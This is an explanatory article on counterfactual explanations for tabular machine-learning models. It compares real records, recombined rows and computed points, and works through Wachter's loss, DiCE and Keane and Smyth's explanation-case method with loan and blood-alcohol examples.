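# Real and synthetic cases in counterfactual explanations for tabular data

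## What a counterfactual explanation is and where its values come from

A counterfactual explanation explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model by describing a similar case that would have received a different prediction. Suppose a bank's model turns down a customer who earns $12,000 a year and has other debts. The customer learns that the model would have approved an otherwise identical applicant who earned $15,000 and had no other debts, and those two differences are the explanation. This example comes from Guidotti's *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them* (2022), a survey of dozens of methods for producing such explanations. Researchers have proposed counterfactual explanations for lending, hiring, medical diagnosis and university admission, mostly to explain "black boxes", which are models, such as neural networks, that are too complex for anyone to read directly.

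In tabular data, each row is a case, usually a person, and each column is a feature, such as income or age. The row to be explained is the query, and a similar row with a different prediction is the counterfactual. Guidotti's survey defines a counterfactual for a model b and a query x as a case x′ where b(x′) differs from b(x) and the difference between x and x′ is minimal. Anyone with access to the model can check the first condition by running x′ through it. The second condition is looser because the survey lets the meaning of "minimal" depend on the application.

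Neither condition requires x′ to describe a real person. It can be somebody's actual record, a mixture of values from several records, or a set of numbers that an algorithm computed.

### Feature importance and causes

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish two questions that a refused applicant might ask. The answer to "Why was Alice refused?" is that her income is $20,000. Only the second question, "Why was she not accepted?", has a counterfactual answer, which is that she would have been accepted with an income of $35,000.

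Many popular tools explain a decision with a list of features ranked by importance. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) shows that such a list reveals little about how to change the decision. A loan applicant who learns that income and loan amount mattered most still does not know whether changing one of them would be enough, whether both must change, or whether changing both would still not be enough.

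A small constructed system shows that a feature can get a large importance weight without affecting the decision. The system has three yes/no features, A1, A2 and A3, all equal to 1 for the query. The score is A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3, and the system answers yes when the score reaches 1. The query scores 22. SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among the features, gives A1 and A2 a weight of 6 each and A3 a weight of 10. Yet A3 cannot affect the decision, because the score reaches 1 without it if A1 or A2 is 1, and A3 adds nothing if both are 0.

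Computing the weights for the decision instead of the score correctly gives A3 a weight of 0, but it can still give the same weights to systems that behave differently. The weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 both for the original system and for one whose score is A1 × A2. In the original system, the decision flips only if A1 and A2 both change, while in the second, either change is enough. Counterfactual explanations show this difference. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP was designed to explain scores.

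A counterfactual also shows which input changes cause a model's prediction to change, which is easy to mistake for a claim about causes in the world. For example, a model that predicts salaries may have learned that expensive haircuts correlate with high pay. Entering an expensive haircut might then raise its prediction, but getting one wouldn't raise anyone's salary.

People do seem to make this mistake. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 364 participants across two online experiments to advise Tom, a friend who wants a higher salary. Some participants learned only that an AI system predicted a salary below £30,000. Others also read counterfactuals, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. This second group was more willing to recommend the change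 to Tom, although they did not rate the features as better predictors of salary than the first group did. The effect in the first experiment was small, and it was not significant for education and job sector, which people already believed to matter. In the second experiment, adding a note that AI systems learn correlations reduced the recommendations to the level of the prediction-only group.

### Two counterfactuals for one drinker

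Some counterfactuals help a person much more than others. In *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, Keane and Smyth (2020) imagine a partygoer whose phone app predicts that he is over the alcohol limit for driving. They compare his case with two others from a collection of blood-alcohol cases, both under the limit.

| Feature | Test case | One feature differs | Four features differ |
|---|---|---|---|
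| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Duration of drinking | 1 hour | **1.5 hours** | **3 hours** |
| Gender | Male | Male | **Female** |
| Meal | Empty stomach | Empty stomach | **Full stomach** |
| Units of alcohol | 6 | 6 | **6.5** |
| Prediction | Over the limit | Under the limit | Under the limit |

The middle case is useful to the man because it shows that the same amount of alcohol over an extra half hour would have left him under the limit. The case on the right also meets the requirement of a different prediction, but it is much harder to learn from because he cannot tell which of the four differences changed the prediction. The woman in that record even drank more than he did, which on its own would make her more likely to be over the limit.

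Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual "good" if it differs from the query in at most two features. They take the limit from psychological research on how people learn unfamiliar categories, where single-feature differences make the task easier. They say nobody had tested it specifically for explanations of AI systems, so it is best read as a working convention.

### Three sources of a counterfactual

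Both alternatives in the table are complete records from the collection. Counterfactuals of this kind are called real, or "native" in some papers. The usual way to find one is to search the data for the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the record closest to the query among those the model puts in the other class.

A recombined counterfactual is a new row that combines the query's values with values from real records. For the partygoer, a method could keep his weight, gender, empty stomach and six units, copy the three-hour duration from the woman's record, and then check that the model's prediction changes for the new row. Each value comes from a real person, though perhaps no single person had all of them.

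The last option is to compute the values by optimisation, by random sampling or with a generative model, which learns the patterns in a dataset and produces similar new rows. The result is a generated counterfactual, and its values need not occur anywhere in the data. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021) gives the example of a house that would sell for more if it had 2.32 bedrooms. Recombined and generated counterfactuals are both synthetic, meaning that neither is a complete real record.

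Most methods compute a counterfactual's values rather than copying them from a real record. Guidotti found this in the survey, and *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers* (2023) reports the same. One reason is that real records close enough to the case being explained to be useful are rare.

Papers use the word "endogenous" differently, so readers can't tell from the term alone whether a counterfactual is a real record or a mixture of values from different records. Guidotti calls a method "endogenous" if it selects whole examples from a dataset or builds new ones from values found there. Smyth and Keane use the word for a type of synthetic counterfactual, which excludes complete records. *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers* uses it for counterfactuals that a method searches for in a given dataset.

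The label "instance-based" is also an unreliable guide to whether a counterfactual is a real record. Guidotti defines instance-based methods as ones that select the most similar examples from a dataset, but includes Keane and Smyth's technique and NICE, both of which can build new rows. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024) likewise groups methods that return a neighbour's record with methods that merge features from several. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the label both for NICE and for a technique that returns a training record. A method described as instance-based may therefore return somebody's entire row or a row that is nobody's actual record, and the only way to know is to check the algorithm's output.

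The terms also encourage too much confidence in counterfactuals that combine values from different records. Guidotti writes that endogenous counterfactuals naturally guarantee plausibility, which seems too strong for these combinations. An age of 19 and a job tenure of 30 years can each come from a real record, but no one can have both.

### A loan example, and what makes a counterfactual good

An invented lender makes the usual quality criteria easier to see. Its model scores each application as follows and accepts any score of 20 or more:

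score = income/1000 + 2 × savings/1000 + 3 × years in job − 2 × loan/1000

| Feature | Refused applicant | Nearest accepted real applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 32,000 | 38,000 |
| Savings | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Years in job | 1 | 4 |
| Loan requested | 15,000 | 12,000 |
| Score | 32 + 4 + 3 − 30 = 9 | 38 + 12 + 12 − 24 = 38 |

The refused applicant is the query and falls 11 points short. The accepted applicant is the nearest unlike neighbour, and so is the obvious choice for a real counterfactual.

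A counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the other prediction. The neighbour's record is valid, since 38 exceeds 20. Papers usually report validity as a rate. For example, *FlowCF* (2026), which introduces a generative method, reports the share of explained cases whose counterfactual receives the other prediction.

Coverage is the share of queries for which a method returns a valid counterfactual. If a method returns counterfactuals for only half of all queries, and all of them are valid, it has perfect validity among its answers and a coverage of one half. Some papers define coverage more strictly. Smyth and Keane, for example, count a query as covered only if it gets a counterfactual that differs from it in few features.

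Sparsity is how few features differ between the query and the counterfactual. Here all four differ, so the neighbour scores poorly on sparsity. Proximity is how small the total distance is, however many features differ. In Guidotti's example, raising an income from $12,000 to $15,000 changes only one feature, whereas clearing other debts and owning a car changes two but may be a smaller change overall. Which counts as closer depends on the distance formula, which has to put a year in a job and a thousand in savings on a common scale.

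Plausibility is how likely such a case is to occur in the population the data come from. Researchers measure it in different ways, which can give different results. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, fits a statistical model of the data and computes how probable the counterfactual is under it. Guidotti's benchmark uses the distance to the nearest known record, which, according to the survey, can miss unrealistic combinations of values. A real record gets a perfect result on the distance measure even if the person it describes is very unusual.

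Actionability is whether the person concerned could make the suggested changes. *PAR* (2026), another recent method, checks for features that cannot change and for features that can move in only one direction. A suggestion to spend three more years in the job would pass such a check, but it would be of little use to someone who needs the loan now. Counterfactuals that fail the check can still be informative. For example, an auditor can act on the finding that changing only an applicant's race would reverse a refusal, even though the applicant cannot.

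These properties can conflict. The neighbour's record is valid and real, but matching it would mean changing everything and overshooting the threshold by 18 points. In *PAR*'s experiments, greater plausibility often meant lower proximity, across methods. Guidotti's benchmark found no method that guaranteed all the desired properties at once.

A method can have a lower average distance because it fails on the harder queries, so comparing averages can mislead when methods differ in coverage. When Smyth and Keane compared two versions of their earlier technique, the version that answered many more queries also produced counterfactuals that were further from the query on average. They attribute the increase to the extra counterfactuals in the calculation.

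Some requirements for counterfactual explanations conflict logically. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always return an answer, suggest only values that differ from the query's, and also guarantee that every case with the suggested values gets a different prediction. Suppose a model with two yes/no features accepts an applicant only when exactly one feature is "yes", and the query has "no" for both. Switching either feature to "yes" leads to acceptance, so ordinary valid counterfactuals exist. But neither "yes" guarantees acceptance by itself, because an applicant with two is refused. A method that suggests only changed values and guarantees a different prediction would therefore have no answer for this applicant.

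## Wachter's search: counterfactuals computed without any real case

In the loan example, the nearest accepted applicant clears the threshold by a wide margin. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed computing a closer point instead of searching the records for one. Guidotti calls this probably the most famous counterfactual method, and several later methods in the survey extend it.

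### The loss and the distance

The method gives every possible point x′ a number, the loss, and looks for the point where the loss is lowest:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the query, f(x′) is the model's output for the new point x′, and y′ is the output that would bring the desired decision, such as a score of 20 from the lender. The first term is the squared gap between the output and the target, and the second is the distance between the new point and the query. The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily the first term counts relative to the second. Neither term compares x′ with a real record.

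For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features k, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD measures how much a feature varies in the data. For example, savings balances of 0, 1,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 50,000 have a median of 4,000, and they differ from it by 4,000, 3,000, 0, 3,000 and 46,000. The MAD is the median of those differences, 3,000. If the richest saver had 500,000 instead, the MAD would still be 3,000, but the more common standard deviation would grow roughly tenfold. Wachter and colleagues chose the MAD partly because it resists outliers. They add up absolute rather than squared changes because this tends to produce counterfactuals in which most features stay the same.

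The search for the lowest loss then runs as follows:

1. Choose a target y′, random starting values for x′ and a starting value for λ.
2. Adjust the values of x′ in small steps that lower the loss. If the model's output changes smoothly with its input, as a neural network's does, the gradient (the slope of the loss in each feature) gives the direction of each step. The authors use Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. In training, Adam adjusts the model's weights while the data stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the data point moves.
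3. Compare the model's output with the target. If the gap is still too large, raise λ and go back to step 2.
4. Repeat the search from other random starting values, since any one run can get stuck at a point that is only better than its immediate surroundings. Keep the best result.

### The loan example

Suppose the MADs in the lender's data are 8,000 for income, 3,000 for savings, 3 for years in the job and 4,000 for the loan. The refused applicant is 11 points short. Changing a feature by one MAD adds 8 points for income, 6 for savings, 9 for years in the job and 8 for a smaller loan. Years in the job add the most points per MAD, so splitting the change among several features would increase the distance. The closest accepted point therefore changes only years in the job, from 1 to about 4.67, at a distance of 11/9, or about 1.22.

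| Feature | Refused applicant | Computed, absolute changes | Computed, squared changes | Nearest accepted real applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 32,000 | 32,000 | 34,873 | 38,000 |
| Savings | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,808 | 6,000 |
| Years in job | 1 | 4.67 | 2.21 | 4 |
| Loan requested | 15,000 | 15,000 | 13,563 | 12,000 |
| Score | 9 | 20 | 20 | 38 |
| MAD distance from query | 0 | 1.22 | 1.39 | 3.83 |

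The real applicant's distance is 3.83 (0.75 for income, 1.33 for savings, 1 for years and 0.75 for the loan), about three times that of the computed point. The fourth column comes from squaring each MAD-scaled change before adding them up. Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones, so the resulting counterfactual changes all four features slightly and is harder to put into words.

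The example also shows why the search has to raise λ. If λ is below about 0.005, the query itself has the lowest loss, because the penalty for missing the target is too small to outweigh the distance added by any change. At 0.01 the best point has 2.8 years in the job and a score of 14.4. At 0.1 the score is 19.4, and at 1 it is 19.94. The score never reaches 20, because closing the last fraction of a point always adds more to the distance term than it removes from the first term. In practice the search stops within some tolerance of the target, so a lender with a strict threshold would have to aim slightly above 20. Guidotti considers it a drawback that users have no clear way to choose the tolerance or the starting λ.

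Which feature the counterfactual changes depends on the MADs as much as on the model. If the MAD for years in the job were 2 instead of 3, one MAD would add only 6 points, and the closest accepted point would change the income or the loan instead. A MAD measures how much a feature varies between people, which may have little to do with how hard that feature is for this applicant to change.

### Why the authors needed no real record

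Wachter and colleagues wrote about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, shortly before it took effect in 2018. Scholars disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues read it as giving no legally binding right, and they saw practical obstacles too. Complex models are hard to explain to lay people, and even the small neural network in one of their demonstrations had 941 weights. Companies also have an interest in protecting their trade secrets and other customers' privacy.

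They argued that an explanation could avoid these obstacles if it served the person affected instead of describing the model. It should help that person understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. A sentence such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan" can do all three. It describes what the lender's model would have decided if the applicant's own data had been different, so it can be true even if nobody with exactly those details exists.

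Using another person's real record as a counterfactual could cause legal trouble. The GDPR lets people see the data that a company holds on them, but Wachter and colleagues point out that this right of access must not expose other people's personal data. They say one advantage of counterfactuals is that "no data of other data subjects" needs to be disclosed.

The aim of contesting decisions also explains why Wachter and her colleagues were willing to change one feature and hold the rest fixed. An applicant who learns that income made the difference can check whether the lender recorded it correctly, instead of checking what may be tens of thousands of items. Treating the features as independent is reasonable for this purpose, because a recording error can affect one value without changing any other. It is less reasonable for advice, because nobody can spend another three years and eight months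 in a job without getting older, and their income and savings will probably change as well. Wachter and her colleagues accept that changing one attribute may have unanticipated effects on others. They suggest that a company could agree by contract to grant the preferred outcome to anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set time.

The phrase "without opening the black box" applies to the person who receives the explanation. Whoever runs the gradient search needs access to more than the model's predictions.

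The search uses real data only as summaries. The MADs come from the dataset, and in a second demonstration Wachter and colleagues also limited each variable to its range in the training data. In that demonstration, a neural network predicted diabetes risk for women of Pima heritage from eight variables, and the search looked for changes that would bring a woman's risk score to 0.5. For one woman, the answer was an insulin level of 154.3. Such limits rule out impossible values for single variables, but they allow combinations that no patient has.

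Wachter and colleagues knew of this weakness from image recognition, where researchers use nearly the same search to find changes that people can't notice but that make a model mislabel a picture. These changes apparently work because the altered picture lies slightly outside the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the query, but of these two requirements, their loss includes only closeness.

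### DiCE: several counterfactuals at once

The closest counterfactual may be of no use to the person who gets it, as with the applicant who needs a loan now and would have to wait more than three years. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiCE that computes a set of k different counterfactuals, c₁ to cₖ, together. Its loss extends Wachter's:

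(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The first two terms are again a penalty for missing the desired prediction y and a distance from the query, now averaged over the set. The third lowers the loss when the counterfactuals differ from one another. Diversity is the determinant of a k × k matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance) for each pair of counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals at distance D, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3. Moving two near-copies apart therefore lowers the loss much more than further separating two counterfactuals that already differ.

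The penalty for missing the target also differs from Wachter's. Suppose a model outputs a probability of approval, approves anything above 0.5, and has a target of 1. Wachter's squared gap keeps shrinking until the probability reaches 1, which encourages larger changes than the applicant needs. Mothilal and colleagues use a penalty that falls to zero at a probability of about 0.73, safely past the threshold. After the search, an optional step reduces the number of changed features by resetting numerical features that changed only slightly to the query's values, as long as the prediction holds.

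Users can restrict the search by giving a feature a permitted range, such as an income of no more than 200,000, or by listing the features that may change. If the refused applicant's years in the job had to stay at 1, the smallest remaining changes would be to an income of 43,000 or a loan of 9,500, both at a MAD distance of 1.38. A method that returns a single answer would have to pick one arbitrarily, but a diverse set could include both.

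Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, lending, credit risk and reoffending, with 500 randomly chosen queries from each. One method they compared it with ran Wachter's search from several random starting points, which Wachter and colleagues had suggested as a way to find diverse counterfactuals. This method worked well on one of the lending datasets, but when it was asked for ten counterfactuals on the reoffending data, most of its results were duplicates or invalid. Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were distinct and valid on every dataset, though they generally lay further from the query.

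Diversity did not make the suggestions realistic. In the income data, the model predicted that a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education and a service job earned no more than $50,000. One of her counterfactuals was a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. More than a third of the counterfactuals that changed someone's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age. For people who already had an advanced degree, as many as half of the counterfactuals suggested a lower one. The proposed remedy is to let users state rules, such as that more education requires a higher age, and to discard the counterfactuals that break them.

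### Categories and decision trees

A gradient search changes values by small amounts, which works better for income than for race, occupation or home ownership. Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. The dataset coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black. Their first search, which used plain squared distance, returned race values of 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0 for five students.

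Restricting race to the range from 0 to 1 would still have allowed values such as 0.3, so Wachter et al. ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer answer. The search now gave absurd grade-point averages, −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, because this distance did not account for grades having a much narrower range than exam scores. With the MAD distance, the grades of all five students did not change. The counterfactuals for the two black students changed their race to white as well as their exam scores, which is evidence that the model's predictions depended on race. Wachter et al. note that a counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have shown that the predictions were independent of race.

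Fixing each category in turn is practical for one yes/no feature. The credit-risk dataset that Mothilal and colleagues used has 15 categorical features, and even if each had only two values, the search would have to run on 32,768 combinations.

DiCE handles categorical features with one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column. For example, a customer who rents has a 1 under "rent" and a 0 under "mortgage" and "own". During the search these columns can take any value between 0 and 1, with a heavy penalty if they do not add up to 1. At the end, DiCE picks the category with the highest value. A search might finish at 0.30 for rent, 0.45 for mortgage and 0.25 for own, which adds up to 1 and is rounded to "mortgage". But the model's output for that fractional mixture is a poor guide to its output for a customer with a mortgage, so the rounded row must be run through the model again.

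Distance is also awkward to measure between categories. The MAD is zero whenever more than half of the records share one value, as in almost any yes/no column, so the formula would divide by zero. DiCE counts every change of category as 1 and no change as 0. This treats getting a university degree as no harder than any other change of category, though the authors acknowledge that a degree is quite hard to get. Users can correct for this by giving features their own weights.

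Some models have no useful gradient for a search to follow. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, such as whether the applicant has been in the job for more than three years. Going from one year to two doesn't change the tree's output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show that passing three years would change it. Tree ensembles, which combine many trees, have the same problem. Lenders and hospitals might well choose these models, since *NICE* (2021), which introduces a method that starts from real records, notes that they are often among the best for tabular data. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (2021) names categorical features and missing gradients as the main limits of gradient-based methods.

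*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) describes evolutionary search as a common way around the second difficulty. The search keeps a pool of candidate rows, alters and mixes them at random, retains the best and repeats. It needs only the model's predictions. Guidotti describes several alternatives. One, FOCUS, replaces the abrupt splits in the trees with smooth approximations and then uses Adam, as Wachter's method does. Another, published two years before Wachter's paper, translates the trees into logical formulas and passes them to an optimisation program. With all these techniques, the counterfactual's values still need not come from anybody's record.

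The software library that grew out of DiCE offers an exception, a method that looks for counterfactuals among real cases. DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* demonstrates three methods that need no gradients: random sampling, a genetic algorithm and a KD-tree, which is an index that finds a row's nearest neighbours without comparing it with every other row. The DiCE documentation describes the KD-tree option as a source of counterfactuals "from a given training dataset". For the refused applicant, it would look for someone like the accepted applicant in the table instead of computing 4.67 years. If a user then applied DiCE's sparsity step, some values could revert to the refused applicant's, and the row would no longer be anyone's complete record.

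DiCE's KD-tree search requires the entire training dataset, so a check in the source code blocks that option for users who keep their data private. Random sampling works without the dataset, as DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations without access to training data* shows. A published result for "DiCE" may concern either generated or real counterfactuals, depending on the setting.

### How common computed counterfactuals are

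Guidotti's survey lists 60 methods by search strategy. Nine of them work only on images or text, which leaves 51 that can handle tabular data.

| Strategy | All methods | Usable on tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation: minimise a loss | 30 | 26 |
| Heuristic search: improve a candidate step by step | 20 | 15 |
| Decision tree: imitate the model with a tree and use its branches | 5 | 5 |
| Instance-based: select similar examples from a dataset | 4 | 4 |
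| Brute force: try many combinations of values | 1 | 1 |

The methods in these figures are grouped by how they search, which shows only indirectly where the values come from. Guidotti also classifies the methods by source and finds that most are "exogenous", meaning that they do not guarantee values that occur in the data. These correspond to generated counterfactuals. Guidotti's "endogenous" group also includes recombined counterfactuals, which are synthetic too, so the synthetic majority must be at least as large as the exogenous one.

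The survey is good evidence for the literature up to about 2021, with some bias towards well-known work. Terminology varied too much for a systematic keyword search, so Guidotti started from highly cited papers and followed their citations in both directions. The similar statement in *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers* adds little, because it directly follows a reference to a survey and gives no count. The habit may have lasted, since *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, published in 2026, still defines the classic task of finding a counterfactual as an optimisation problem.

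Better results do not seem to explain this dominance. In Guidotti's benchmark, methods that selected real examples or used only real feature values were typically more effective and offered the best trade-offs, although they were not outstanding on any single property. Optimisation, however, is easy to adapt. A researcher who wants counterfactuals with another property can add a term to the loss or change the distance, as one group did for credit applications by weighting the features that best separated accepted from rejected applicants. A search through real records is limited to the people in the data.

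## Keane and Smyth's count of usable real cases in twenty datasets

How much this limits a method depends on how many people in the data resemble the query but got the other decision, which is what Keane and Smyth counted. They worked from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and adapting its solution. They argued that real records should make plausible counterfactuals because they describe cases that actually occurred. To their surprise, good counterfactuals were so rare that relying on real cases looked at first like a bad idea.

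### The count

Keane and Smyth took 20 datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection on which researchers often test new methods. In each dataset they compared records from different classes, pair by pair, and counted the features on which the two records differed. A pair was good if it had at most two differences, the same limit that separates the partygoer's two counterfactuals. Seven of the datasets show the pattern:

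| Dataset | Records | Features | 1 differs | 2 differ | 3 differ | 4 differ | 5 or more differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol | 9,291 | 7 | 0% | 1.5% | 23% | 3% | 72% |
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 0% | 0.3% | 8.8% | 91% | – |
| Yeast | 1,484 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 94.9% |
| Bupa liver | 345 | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 96.8% |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |
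| German credit | 914 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Sonar | 208 | 60 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of pairs. In 17 of the 20 datasets, the shares with one and with two differences are both 0%. The exceptions are the blood-alcohol data, iris, and a set of voting records, the last two with 0.3% each. Keane and Smyth also sampled more than 50 further collections of blood-alcohol cases, which they generated with a mechanical model of alcohol levels, and found the same shortage in all of them.

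### From pairs to people

The share of pairs that are good is a poor guide to how many people could receive a good real counterfactual. A lender with 1,000 refused and 1,000 accepted applicants would have a million pairs of one refused and one accepted applicant. If every refused applicant had exactly one good counterfactual among the accepted ones, only 0.1% of pairs would be good, yet every refused applicant could receive one. The share would also be 0.1% if one refused applicant had 1,000 good counterfactuals and the others had none, but then only that applicant could receive one.

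The published figures are consistent with either situation. The blood-alcohol data contain 19 million pairs, so 1.5% is about 285,000 good pairs, or at least 30 per record on average. For German credit, a share that rounds to 0% could mean anywhere from no good pairs to 88 among 177,000, and 88 pairs could involve as many as 176 of the 914 applicants.

The count also treats small and large differences the same. Incomes of 32,000 and 32,001 don't match, so datasets with many finely measured features will have almost no good pairs, however similar the people are.

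The number of features has a large effect too. Suppose two records have a 50% chance of agreeing on each feature, independently of the others. With five features, half of all pairs would differ in two or fewer, but with 20, as in German credit, only about 0.02% would. A fixed limit of two is therefore much stricter for datasets with many features. Raising the limit to three would increase the share of good pairs in the blood-alcohol data from 1.5% to 24.5%, but would still leave German credit at 0%.

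Keane and Smyth acknowledge that exact matching is conservative for numerical features. They report that the share of good pairs usually stays very low even if values within 1% of each other count as equal. They then switch to a more informative measure, which they call explanatory competence or explanatory coverage:

explanatory coverage = records with at least one good counterfactual in the data ÷ all records

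This measure counts records instead of pairs, and the results look better. With a matching tolerance of 0.02, just over 20% of the Abalone records have a good real counterfactual, whereas 0% of the pairs in the first count were good. In the liver data, 4% of records have one at a tolerance of 0.025. The average across the five datasets in the second experiment, with tolerances of 1–2%, is about 11%.

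That 11% is a better guide than the table to what real records can offer. About one person in nine could receive a complete real record that differs from their own in at most two features. That is far more than you would expect from the table, but still too few for a lender that has to explain every refusal. The 11% is an average over only five datasets and would change with the tolerance.

A tolerance can also hide differences that affect the decision. Two applicants to the lender in the earlier example might differ by 1,000 in income and 500 in savings, and a generous tolerance would treat them as equal on both features. Together these differences are worth two points, which can turn a refusal into an acceptance. The explanation would then attribute the whole change to the one or two features outside the tolerance. Keane and Smyth describe those features as solely responsible for the change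 of class, which is strictly true only when the others match exactly.

### Explanation cases

Their remedy makes use of the few good pairs that a dataset does contain. If two otherwise similar applicants got different decisions and differed only in savings and loan size, those may be the right features to change for a third applicant who resembles them. Keane and Smyth call such a pair an explanation case. The method works as follows:

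1. Find all pairs of records that belong to different classes and differ in at most two features, within the tolerance. Store each pair twice, since either record can play the part of the case to be explained.
2. Retrieve the stored pair whose first record is most similar to the query.
3. Build a new row. For the features on which the pair matches, copy the query's own values. For the one or two on which it differs, copy the values of the pair's second record.
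4. Run the new row through the model. If the prediction differs from the query's, the row is a good counterfactual.
5. If the prediction is still the same, keep the choice of features but try other values for them. Take these values from other records in the second record's class, starting with the one nearest to the query, and stop when the prediction changes. If no record's values work, the method fails.

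Suppose a new applicant asks the lender from the earlier example for a loan of 27,000. The model scores this applicant 10, and approval requires 20. The most similar stored pair is a refused applicant and an accepted one who differ only in savings and loan amount.

| Feature | Query | Stored pair: refused | Stored pair: accepted | First attempt | Next accepted neighbour | Final counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
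| Income | 50,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 50,000 | 54,000 | 50,000 |
| Savings | 4,000 | 4,000 | **6,000** | **6,000** | 7,000 | **7,000** |
| Years in job | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Loan requested | 27,000 | 28,000 | **26,000** | **26,000** | 24,000 | **24,000** |
| Score | 10 | 13 | 21 | 16 | 35 | 22 |

The method first copies the accepted applicant's savings and loan into the query's row. The result scores only 16 points, because the query has a lower income and less time in the job than the people in the pair. The method then tries the next accepted neighbour, whose savings and loan bring the score to 22. The applicant learns that the model would have approved a loan of 24,000 with savings of 7,000.

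The accepted applicant in the stored pair is slightly closer to the query than the final counterfactual, with a MAD distance of 1.5 compared with 1.75. But that applicant differs from the query on all four features, so the method gives up a little proximity for much better sparsity.

The final row is a recombined counterfactual, so Keane and Smyth solve the shortage of good real counterfactuals by no longer requiring a counterfactual to be a complete real record.

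They expect the result to be more plausible than a computed point because every value comes from a real case. Taking the borrowed values from a single record rules out some absurd combinations, since those values have occurred together at least once, but they can still clash with the values that stay fixed. Smyth and Keane later made the more careful claim that such counterfactuals stay within the data's distribution, at least for individual feature values.

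### Coverage and distance

Keane and Smyth tested the method on the same five datasets that gave the 11% average. They set aside a random tenth of the records as queries, collected explanation cases from the rest, and repeated this ten times. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a record's class from the most similar records, in place of an opaque model.

| Source of the counterfactual | Average coverage | Average relative distance |
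|---|---|---|
| Complete real record | about 11% | 1 (baseline) |
| New row from the nearest explanation case | just over 40% | about 1.2 |
| With adaptation from further neighbours | just under 94% | about 1.1 |

In a wine dataset of 6,400 records, only 6% had a good real counterfactual, but 559 explanation cases were enough to raise coverage to almost 90%.

More than half of the final coverage comes from step 5. In that step, the explanation case only determines which features to change, and the method tries values from one record after another until the prediction flips. The success rate therefore shows that changing one or two well-chosen features is usually enough to flip the prediction. It is weaker evidence that the specific change in a stored pair also works for another person, since reusing that change alone worked for about 40% of queries.

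Relative distance is the distance between the query and its new counterfactual, divided by the average distance in the existing good pairs. Values above 1 mean the new counterfactuals are further away. The liver dataset had the worst ratio, about 1.55 before adaptation. When both the first attempt and the adaptation succeeded, Keane and Smyth could also pick the closer of the two results, which brought the ratio below 1 in all five datasets.

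The baseline for these ratios comes from the minority of records that already had a good counterfactual. A ratio near 1 means that the method's counterfactuals for other records are about as close as the real ones are for that minority. The ratio does not compare a record's new counterfactual with the nearest real one for the same record. Keane and Smyth use distance as a stand-in for usefulness and say that measuring usefulness directly would require user trials.

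### Using several pairs

The method uses a single explanation case, which determines which features can change. In the loan example, every attempt changes savings and loan size, which doesn't help an applicant who can't save more. If no available values work for those two features, the applicant gets no counterfactual, even if another pair would have produced one.

In *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, Smyth and Keane retrieve the k nearest explanation cases instead of one. For each case, the method tries values from the pair's second record and from similar records in the same class, and it keeps every candidate that passes the model's check. A pair further from the query can produce a closer counterfactual. Suppose the lender's data also contain two applicants, each with an income of 44,000, savings of 5,000 and five years in the job. The model refused the one who asked for 28,000 and accepted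 the one who asked for 21,000. This pair is further from the query than the first pair, but copying the 21,000 loan into the query's row gives 22 points with one change, at a distance of 1.5 instead of 1.75.

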